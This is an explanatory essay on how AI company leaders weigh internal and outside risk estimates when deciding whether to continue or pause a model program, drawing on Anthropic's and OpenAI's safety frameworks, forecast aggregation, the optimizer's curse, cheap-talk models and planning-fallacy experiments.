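# How AI leaders use internal estimates when deciding whether to continue or pause a program

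## What an internal estimate is and how a decision to continue or pause uses it

Leaders of AI programs repeatedly decide whether to keep training a model, use it inside the company, release it, or stop. They can't check everything themselves, so they rely on estimates of what the model can do, when the next one will be ready and how much harm either might cause. An internal estimate is a judgement made by people or AI systems inside the organisation that runs the program. An outside estimate is a judgement of the same quantity by people who do not work for the program, such as evaluators, forecasters, auditors or review committees. A pause stops training, internal use or release, either for a limited time or until the company meets some condition. Most of these decisions start from an internal estimate, so it matters how much weight that estimate deserves when outsiders disagree with it.

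For example, a chief executive might have a report from her own staff, who are confident that a new model is below a danger threshold, and an outside estimate that puts it above. A danger threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the company has said in advance that it will act. Her staff have worked with the model for months and have seen data that no outsider has, but they want their work released and may own shares in the company. The outsiders have less to lose from bad news but also have less information. If she wrongly believes her staff, the company continues with a dangerous model, whereas if she wrongly believes the outsiders, it loses months guarding against a danger that wasn't there.

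Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to this position in November 2026. In August it had published a risk report, its own argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then examined the section about AI systems doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

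### Capability, schedule and risk after safeguards

METR could agree with Anthropic about risk and still doubt its conclusion about the capability threshold, because risk and capability are different quantities. Capability is what a model can do when somebody makes a serious effort to bring it out, through methods such as better prompts, tools, more computing power and further training. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. Schedule is when a capability will arrive, or how much more time and money a project needs. Risk after safeguards is the harm that remains likely once the company has applied its security, monitoring and usage limits. With good controls, a very capable model can pose little risk, possibly less than a weaker model that has no controls and can access the company's code.

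It's easy to confuse an estimate of what a model can do now with a forecast of where the research is heading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document it publishes with a model), dated one day earlier, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but said the judgement was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers present capability and the prospectus covers the direction of the research. A board member who had read only the system card would not have known about the more worrying forecast.

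### The two directions of error

Whether AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do depends on the audience, because overestimating a system's abilities pushes a funding decision toward continuing the program and a safety decision toward pausing it.

| Error | Effect on a funding decision | Effect on a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overstate capability | Money goes to a program that delivers less than it promised | The company pauses, or adds safeguards, without need |
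| Staff understate capability | Funders cut a program that works | The company continues with a model more dangerous than it believes |

An optimistic estimate errs in favour of continuing the program. It overstates the model's capability when the audience is a funder, and understates it when the audience is a safety board. For example, if both are wrongly told that the model cannot yet replace a researcher, the funder may pass up a good investment, and the board may become less cautious and allow work it should have stopped.

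A company can often overrate a model's useful abilities and underrate its dangerous ones without contradicting itself, since writing good software and helping to build a weapon are different skills. In AI research, the ability that makes a model valuable is the same one the threshold is meant to detect. A company that wants to please both those who value this ability and those who worry about it therefore has a motive to describe it in two ways. The errors may not cancel out, because they can appear in different documents with different readers.

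Schedule estimates can also be too short or too long. Staff who promise a product in six months and take eighteen gave their funders an optimistic estimate. If a dangerous capability they expected in three years appears in one, they were optimistic about safety, and the safeguards will probably be late.

### Confidence, accuracy and the two views

Our chief executive can't tell from her staff's confident tone whether they are right about the model. How much she can infer from their confidence depends on their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true. Suppose a team makes a hundred claims and says it is 95% sure of each. If about 95 hold up, the team is well calibrated. If 70 do, it is overconfident, and a leader who knows this should put less than 95% on the team's next "95% sure" claim.

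She will rarely have the hundred claims, because a company makes only a handful of judgements about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Many of those never get a clear verdict because nobody runs the experiment that would settle them. So she has to look at how the staff reached their number. Sometimes they will tell her it is uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for AI research, but added that it was getting harder to rule the threshold out with confidence and that doing so rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

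People also arrive at estimates in two ways. Someone taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the tasks that remain, the model's weak points, and the plan for fixing them. A team that lists eight remaining weeks of work is using this view. Someone taking the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out, as a manager does when recalling that the team's last four projects each took twice as long as planned. Insiders and outsiders can each take either view. Staff can look up their own past record, and an invited expert can focus as narrowly on the details of a model as the people who built it. The outside view works badly when there are few similar cases, as with a model that can do most of a researcher's job.

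### How far the estimator stands from the program

Estimates fall on a scale from internal to outside. The project team is at the internal end, with the most knowledge of the project and the most at stake in the answer. A separate internal review is one step further out. Colleagues who did not build the model read the team's case and look for flaws. They have the same employer as the team, and often the same hopes for it.

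Internal audit goes a step further. Auditors examine an organisation's controls and decision-making and report directly to its board, so the managers they examine can't bury the findings. Listed companies and banks already work this way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could do the same. Auditors could examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response, or the company's governance: who may approve a release, who can override whom, and how concerns are escalated.

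Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but these audits need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date fastest, since people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and last longer, but provide little evidence about what a given model can do. The proposal favours a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists who see secrets according to their clearance. Trade-offs remain, since in-house auditors raise doubts about their independence, hired ones raise the risk of leaks, and frequent audits slow down teams that release a major model about every 110 days. The proposal also has no track record at any AI company. For the chief executive in the example, an auditor would be most useful for checking whether her staff's tests could have detected the danger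 at all, which is a narrower and easier question than whether the danger exists.

An invited evaluator works for another organisation, but the company decides what the evaluator sees and may publish. METR had extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

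Public authorities have legal powers that invited evaluators lack, but so far they mostly read what companies write. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reporting rules. California's SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally, and to report on that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must follow the plan they describe, but neither law sets a minimum standard for it. In the European Union, developers who have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including to build or check other models.

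Outsiders can see least of a model while its developer is using it only internally. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and Delaney and colleagues note that such models get none of the outside testing that comes with a public launch. The company's internal estimate may have been the only one during those weeks.

### Who decides at Anthropic

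Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it first published in 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. It revised the new text four times in under five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Under this version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and other staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft, those comments and any outside feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. After deciding, they pass the decision and the papers to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily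 on the claim that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report first.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. This is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's output, which would less than double the speed of progress.

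The baseline for the comparison has to be progress without much help from AI. Estimating it requires both the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models and a guess about what would have happened without AI tools, which nobody can observe. In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The staff who apply it therefore have a lot of discretion, and two honest teams with the same data could disagree about whether it has been crossed.

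Outside review depends on this same judgement. Anthropic must commission one only if it has concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader couldn't assess it. If staff wrongly place a model below the threshold, Anthropic has no duty to commission a review. A partial remedy added in April 2026 lets the trust request an outside review on its own initiative and requires the trust's approval for the choice of reviewer.

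### What became of the pledge to pause

The original policy had a firmer rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Even then, the wording left the company some discretion. In the May 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready.

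The February 2026 rewrite withdrew the unconditional promise. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, and that delay lasts until Anthropic matches them. Elsewhere Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, and since April it has stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

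The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release, and that the company both makes the safety argument and judges whether it is good enough. A company that badly wants to proceed can always convince itself. The objection seems right about the policy's text, but it doesn't answer the point about competitors, which is strong if a rival would carry on. Anthropic's staff now also have to estimate whether a rival would carry on and how far behind it is, with far less information than they have about their own models. The company admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

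### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both, assesses how capable the model is in each risk category the company tracks and how much risk remains after safeguards, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Separating capabilities from safeguards is useful because it distinguishes a claim that the model can't do something dangerous from a claim that it can but the risk is under control. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may act without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board can review the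 decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For High, OpenAI sets out security controls in some detail, requires independent security audits, and lists possible safeguards against misuse without committing to particular ones. At Critical, it commits to halt further development. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework describes the protections for Critical models in much less detail and does not address withdrawing a model already in use. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also allows itself to judge its safeguards against what competitors do.

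A rule like this makes the decision depend heavily on one judgement. An estimate of "High" means more safeguards and "Critical" means stopping, so staff who are unsure which rating applies to a model know the consequences of each answer.

### Who may object

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite.

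Within decision-making, the companies scored highest on stating how they decide whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They scored far lower on whether anyone has the job of challenging management, where seven scored 10% or less and none scored above 50%. OpenAI's advisory group earned it 50%, the same score as the chipmaker NVIDIA and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic scored 25% because it asked for feedback but had no standing body to give it. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit, and eight had no executive risk officer.

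Anthropic was the only company with a clearly defined officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this person was there to make decisions or to challenge them. Under the July 2026 policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly approve the risk report, so the role looks more like making decisions. Having to sign a decision also leaves the officer badly placed to be its main critic.

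These scores are for documents and depend partly on the assessors' judgement. A company may have internal critics it never mentions in public, or a well-designed committee whose advice is ignored. However, all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, a promise they could have made just by putting it in writing.

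## Theory: how much weight a confident internal report deserves

Suppose the chief executive's staff put the probability of disaster at 2% if work on the new model continues, while the outsiders put it at 10%. Whether she should pause depends on that probability (p), the loss from a disaster (L) and the loss from pausing (C). According to decision theory, she should pause when p × L is greater than C, because she then expects to lose more by continuing than by pausing.

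If the loss is 20 times the cost of the pause, she breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1/20, or 5%. Her staff's estimate is below 5% and the outsiders' is above it, so she has to decide how much to trust each of them.

The rule assumes that the pause averts the whole loss. If a rival would carry on and cause half the expected harm anyway, her pause averts only the other half, and the break-even probability doubles to 10%. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which slowing down can make things worse. Two countries are racing to build superintelligent AI. The risk of extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. By going slowly, the first country cuts the risk by 40 percentage points if its rival also goes slowly, but adds 10 points if its rival rushes. For simplicity,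 the chief executive's example assumes that she has no rival close enough to matter.

### Combining the two numbers

If she combines 2% and 10% by taking their average, she gets 6% and pauses. Many forecasters would instead average the logarithms of the odds and convert back. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of 49 times 9, which is 21. Odds of 1 to 21 are a probability of about 4.5%, so with this method she continues.

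She trusted both groups equally each time but reached opposite decisions. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average. If one group is right and she has no idea which, the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, which averages to 6%. Averaging log-odds can also give incoherent answers. In the post's example, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to the other two. Exactly one outcome must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

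The post also warns that one unreliable source can shift an average of log-odds by any amount. If the staff had claimed 0.1% rather than 2%, the log-odds method would give about 1%, while the plain average would still be just above 5%. Staff who know that their leader averages log-odds can therefore get their way by giving a more extreme number.

The best argument for averaging log-odds is that they measure evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that an expert who reasons correctly starts from some initial log-odds and adds an amount for each piece of evidence. Averaging the experts' log-odds therefore averages their evidence. An expert with good grounds for saying 0.1% has a lot of evidence, which a plain average of probabilities almost ignores. A reader who replied to the post tested this with a simulation in which experts observed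 the same unfolding events at different times. Later observers knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities.

Log-odds also make new evidence easier to handle. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that it roughly doesn't matter whether each expert updates on a new fact before the leader combines their forecasts, or she combines them first and then updates the result. Which average is right for the chief executive still depends on whether the two groups hold different evidence or one of them is wrong. Even if she uses log-odds, she can reach either decision, because she doesn't have to weight the groups equally.

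*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that some experts may be better informed or more reliable, so it is natural to give their forecasts more weight. If a leader gives the outsiders' estimate a weight of 0.6 and her staff's a weight of 0.4, the combined estimate is about 5.3%, and she should pause. The decision changes from continuing to pausing when the weight on the outsiders' estimate reaches about 0.56.

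A standard way to set the weights is to make them inversely proportional to the variance of each side's errors. If the errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, a weight of 0.56 on the outsiders' estimate means that the staff's typical error is about 13% larger than the outsiders'. Nobody can measure the reliability of two groups that finely for a disaster that has never happened. So she can't decide from the formula alone, and has to ask where each side's errors come from.

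### Ten reports that share their errors

Her staff might point out that ten senior people all arrived at about 2%, against one outside team. How much this should impress her depends on whether the ten could all be wrong for the same reason. Let σ² be the variance of the error in each report and ρ the correlation between any two reports' errors. The variance of the average of n reports is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

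If ten reports each have an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the average of the reports has an error variance of 0.64σ². That makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent reports. A hundred such reports would be equivalent to 1.66 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low".

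This has a large effect on the weights. Suppose each outsider is exactly as reliable as each member of staff. If the chief executive wrongly treats her ten reports as independent, she will give a single outsider a weight of about 0.09. With the correlation of 0.6, the right weight is about 0.39, which still leaves the combined risk below 5%. If she adds a second outsider who also says 10%, and whose errors are independent of everyone else's, the outsiders' weight rises to 0.56, more than the ten insiders' combined weight, and the combined risk rises to just above 5%.

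A correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, but staff can easily come to share errors because they run the same tests, watch the same demonstrations and discuss the results with each other. If the tests can't detect a dangerous ability, all ten people will miss it. Ten copies of one AI model reviewing the evidence would probably share even more errors, since they have the same training as well as the same data. Outsiders can share errors too if they all rely on the company's published risk report. The chief executive learns more by asking what evidence each person looked at than by counting how many agree.

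### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too good

Estimates can also err in one direction without anyone intending it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chosen option probably ranked first partly because its estimate was too high. On average, then, it turns out worse than estimated.

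*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation of the size of the effect. With three options of equal true value, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of about 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. With thirty options, the average excess is about twice the standard deviation, because a larger set is more likely to include a very optimistic estimate.

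The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports a mistake in their simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. In this case, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of the chosen option on average.

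Drug development has the same problem. According to the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive*, companies overestimate the expected value of drugs in Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, by 25% to 45% on average, even when the underlying data are unbiased. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in companies that test product changes on random groups of users, where the estimated benefits of the changes chosen for launch are often inflated.

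An AI company that funds the most promising of ten research plans should expect the same disappointment. The curse can also affect a safety estimate. Suppose the staff tried three equally good methods of estimating the risk and reported the lowest result. They may have done so honestly, by looking hard for mistakes in the methods that gave alarming answers and accepting the reassuring one. The curse is stronger here because all three methods estimate the same risk, so their results differ only through error. If a typical error is a factor of two in the odds, the lowest of three will understate the odds by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Correcting for this raises the staff's 2% to about 3.5%. Combining that equally with the outsiders' 10% gives a risk of 6%, so the chief executive should pause.

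Selection also affects outside estimates, because the most alarming ones get the most attention. If the 10% was the highest of thirty outside estimates with errors of this size, the same reasoning would lower it to about 2.7%, and she should continue. So she needs to know how many estimates each side's figure was selected from.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating every estimate as uncertain and adjusting it toward what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine turn out to hold 45 coins, so the box with the exact label was the best choice. Other commenters object that the remedy needs a sensible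 prior expectation, and it isn't obvious where to get one. This is a serious problem for AI risk, where people's prior expectations differ as much as their estimates do. The chief executive can still tell which direction the correction should go.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

Now suppose the staff know the true risk but want a different decision from the one their leader would make if she knew it too. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that people can send without penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser has better information than the decision-maker but a different idea of the best action, he uses such messages to report, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

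*Lecture 4*, from a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), has an example that shows why a vague report can be more credible than an exact one. Suppose a model's safety level can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the leader wants to set the pace of work to match. Her adviser always wants the pace to be 3/16 above the safety level. If she believed every report, an adviser who saw a safety level of 0 would claim 1/4, since a pace of 1/4 is only 1/16 away from what he wants and a pace of 0 is 3/16 away. She can work this out, so she stops believing exact reports. A vaguer report, which says only whether the level is "0 or 1/4" or "1/2 or 3/4", can still be credible if the higher value in each pair is more likely. An adviser who sees 1/4 then has no reason to report the higher pair, because the pace would be well above what he wants.

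In Wolitzky's version with a continuous scale from 0 to 1, each range the adviser can report is wider than the one below it by four times his bias. With a bias of 0.1, he can report only whether safety is below or above 0.3. A warning therefore narrows the possible safety level to 30% of the scale, while a reassuring report narrows it only to the other 70%. If the bias is 0.25 or more, he can't credibly report anything.

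The chief executive has only two options, to pause or to continue, so the ranges are simpler. Suppose her staff fear the disaster as much as she does, but a pause would hurt them three times as much. She would want to pause above 5%, and they would want to pause only above 15%. Whatever number they write down, she learns only whether the risk is above or below 15%. She can rely on a recommendation to pause, since it comes from people who would lose from a pause. If they report 2%, she can conclude only that the risk is below 15%, and she should continue only if she would expect risks in that range to average less than 5%. If the staff would want to continue at any level of risk, she learns nothing from their report.

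She can still get useful information from biased staff by asking them to compare options. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy either one. The customer can't believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, staff who always want to continue might be truthful about which of two models is more dangerous or which safeguard is weakest. Wolitzky doubts how far this result extends, because a seller with even a slight preference for one product might recommend it even if it is worse. The same could happen with staff, who often have a favourite model.

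Better still, the leader can ask for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie about it. Test logs come close to the second case if somebody can check them. If the leader knows that the staff ran twelve tests and sees only nine results, she can assume that the other three were bad. This only works if she has the list of tests before the results come in.

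An outside estimate can make the staff's reports worse, so the leader may gain less from it than she expected. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a decision-maker who has some imperfect information of her own, and shows that in some cases the adviser's report becomes less informative.

Most staff are more sincere than the adviser in these models, who knows the truth and deliberately slants it. They usually believe what they write, but their interests affect how hard they look for bad news. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they have nothing to gain from it, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. So even if a leader concludes that her staff are sincere, their estimate may still be biased.

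### Staff who lose from a pause

The strength of the bias at an AI company would depend partly on what employees would lose in a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that those who build the most capable models would lose the most. They tend to have the highest status and to have worked there longest, and a pause would take away their main work. They could also leave for a competitor and take their knowledge with them. A commenter adds that many are paid partly in shares of future profits, which would lose much of their value if the company stopped developing more capable models.

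This gives the staff a reason to report a low p. It also raises C for the company, which may lose some of its best people if it pauses. If the expected departures raise C by half, the break-even probability rises from 5% to 7.5%. The chief executive should then continue even at the 5.3% she got by leaning toward the outsiders' estimate. The expected departures can therefore make continuing the right decision for the company even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

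The post's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the laboratories govern themselves, so the post's account of staff motives rests on incentives, not on evidence of how staff have behaved. Other incentives favor caution. Employees would also suffer in a disaster, and a safety researcher whose standing depends on finding dangers may overstate them. Outside evaluators have incentives too, since they need the companies they assess to invite them back. Still, the chief executive can find out who gains from each answer more easily than she can find out who is right.

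She can also reduce the bias. The post suggests warning staff early of a possible pause, perhaps with an internal prediction market on whether one will happen, and offering paid leave while it lasts. Commenters suggest paying staff mostly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and giving each employee a second role in safety research to take up if one begins. These measures would make a pause less disruptive and the staff's estimates more believable, but only if the company prepares them in advance.

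### The case for believing the insiders

Insiders have evidence that outsiders lack. They have used models that nobody else has used, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement. They also know about failed training runs, which companies seldom publish. If outsiders fear that a method will soon produce a dangerous ability, and the staff have tried it four times without success, the staff have good reason to give a lower estimate. Discounting their estimate because of their motives discards this evidence.

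If the staff know everything the outsiders know and more, and reason well from it, the outsiders' estimate should get zero weight. The commenter who ran the simulation on averaging made this point about his own model, saying that if you could identify the expert with the most information, you should copy that expert's forecast.

The outsiders may not disagree with the staff's evidence. Suppose both groups started at 10%, perhaps from a general view of how risky such models are. The outsiders found nothing new and stayed there, while the staff ran their tests and came down to 2%. The 2% then already includes everything behind the 10%, so averaging the two would count the starting point again. If instead both had started at 2%, the staff had learned nothing, and the outsiders had found something alarming that moved them to 10%, the right answer would be 10%. *Average probabilities, not log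 odds* makes the same point about independent evidence, which can justify a combined figure outside the range of the individual ones. So the chief executive should ask each group what it believed before it looked and what changed its mind.

A defender of the staff can accept that they are biased and still object to giving them less weight. If the staff always understate the odds by a factor of two, the leader should double their odds and use the result in full. This turns 2% into about 3.9%, and she continues the program. If she trusts the staff's information completely, a pause makes sense only if they understate the odds by a factor of at least about 2.6.

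This seems right when the leader knows the size of the bias. But the chief executive has no record of past disaster forecasts to measure it from, so she doesn't know whether to multiply the odds by one, two or ten. An unknown bias acts like extra error, which is a good reason to give the estimate less weight.

The staff's advantage is also greatest on questions that their private evidence answers. Their account should usually prevail on what a model did in testing or why a run failed, especially if they can show the records to someone who can check them. It's much less clear that months of working with a model help anyone judge how often safeguards fail in the real world, or whether the tests missed something. On these questions the staff have less of an advantage but the same motives. Outsiders deserve most weight when they have seen the private evidence, as METR did in part at Anthropic,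 because it is then much harder to dismiss them as uninformed.

### What a short pause for testing is worth

Before choosing between continuing and a full pause, the chief executive could stop briefly and run a test. The combined estimate is 4.5%, at which she would narrowly continue. Suppose the test gives a positive result for 80% of models that would cause a disaster (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of those that wouldn't (its specificity).

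Out of 1,000 such cases, 45 would end in disaster. The test catches 36 of them and misses 9. It also wrongly flags about 96 of the 955 harmless cases. A positive result therefore means a 27% risk of disaster (36 in about 132), so she should pause. After a negative result, the risk is 1% (9 in about 868), and she should continue.

Without the test, she continues and expects to lose 4.5% of L, which is 0.9C. With it, she pauses about 13% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.13C, and the disasters that the test misses add another 0.18C. Her expected loss falls from 0.9C to about 0.31C, so the test is worth up to about 0.6C. If a full pause would last six months and its losses built up evenly, it would be worth stopping for up to about three and a half months to get the result. The calculation assumes that the disaster can't happen while the test is running.

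The value of the test depends on the estimate she starts from:

| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | Nothing |
| 2% (the staff's figure) | 14% | 0.5% | 0.21C |
| 4.5% (combined equally) | 27% | 1% | 0.59C |
| 10% (the outsiders' figure) | 47% | 2.4% | 0.43C |

The staff and the outsiders disagree about whether to pause, but both should want the test if it costs less than about 0.2C. It might reveal a danger the staff had missed, or show the outsiders, who would otherwise pause, that a full pause isn't needed.

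At 0.5% the test is worth nothing, because even a positive result leaves the risk below 5% and she would continue regardless. If this confidence is misplaced, she will turn down a test she needs. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that people tend to be overconfident and to neglect the possibility of surprise, and so may underestimate the value of new information. A very confident internal report can therefore do harm by making it seem both right to continue and pointless to check.

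The test's accuracy is also an estimate, usually an internal one, because nobody has a large collection of models known to cause disasters on which to measure its sensitivity. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models rather than 80%, it is worth about 0.33C, and a negative result lowers the risk only to about 2.6%. The problems of shared errors, selection and interest also return when staff choose the test and interpret the result. She can limit these problems by having outsiders help design the test and by agreeing in advance which result will lead to a pause.

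She must also be able to stop if the result is positive. Carlsmith argues that there is an especially strong case for building this ability in advance, so that developers can slow down if the evidence of danger grows. If she would reverse a pause because half the research staff resigned over it, even a perfect test would not change what the company does.

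## Experiments on why people estimate their own projects optimistically

### Planning from the details of the task

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They attributed it to the inside view, which means estimating a project's length by thinking through its steps and how long they would take. This leaves out time for unforeseen trouble.

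Large public works are poor evidence for this explanation, because their promoters sometimes understate the cost on purpose to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, instead studied students, who had much less to gain from a false date. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would submit it. The students predicted an average of 34 days but took an average of 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Only 30% met their own date. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met that date. A leader who asks her staff for a worst case may therefore get a date that they are more likely than not to miss.

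Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. If staff expect one project to finish before another, their leader can trust that order more than either predicted date.

Buehler and his co-authors tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to look efficient. They asked 104 students to name tasks they meant to finish within a week, and warned some of them that the researchers would check their predictions. The warning made no difference. Students expected their academic work to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. On average, they were 74% sure of meeting their dates, but they met 37% of them. So they seem to have been sincere but badly calibrated. In another experiment, however, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. A wish to impress may therefore explain part of the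 effect, and it would matter more at a company, where names are attached to schedules.

The researchers had 78 students say their thoughts aloud while making predictions. About 71% of the thoughts described how the work would go, 3% concerned possible obstacles, and 1% concerned problems on earlier projects. When the researchers then asked about a project that had run late, students gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. An engineer whose last model was two months late because of a fault in the data centre can truthfully say that the fault is gone. If he therefore expects no delay, his forecast will still be bad, because the next delay will have a different cause.

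If people are too optimistic because they ignore the past, reminding them of it should help. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group made predictions without any reminder. A "recall" group first reported how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A "recall and connect" group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed that pattern, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date. In a fifth study, 123 other students, acting as observers, predicted when members of the control group would finish.

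| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recall group | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recall and connect group | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers of the control group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Remembering past assignments did not by itself make students less optimistic. They could report that they usually finished about a day before the deadline and then predict that they would finish this assignment several days early. Connecting the past to the present task removed the optimism on average, but the errors were as large as before because some students now guessed too late while others still guessed too early. This helps a leader with many projects, because her total budget will come out about right. It helps a leader with one model and one release date less, though it does make a missed date less likely.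 Of the students who made the connection, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of the control group.

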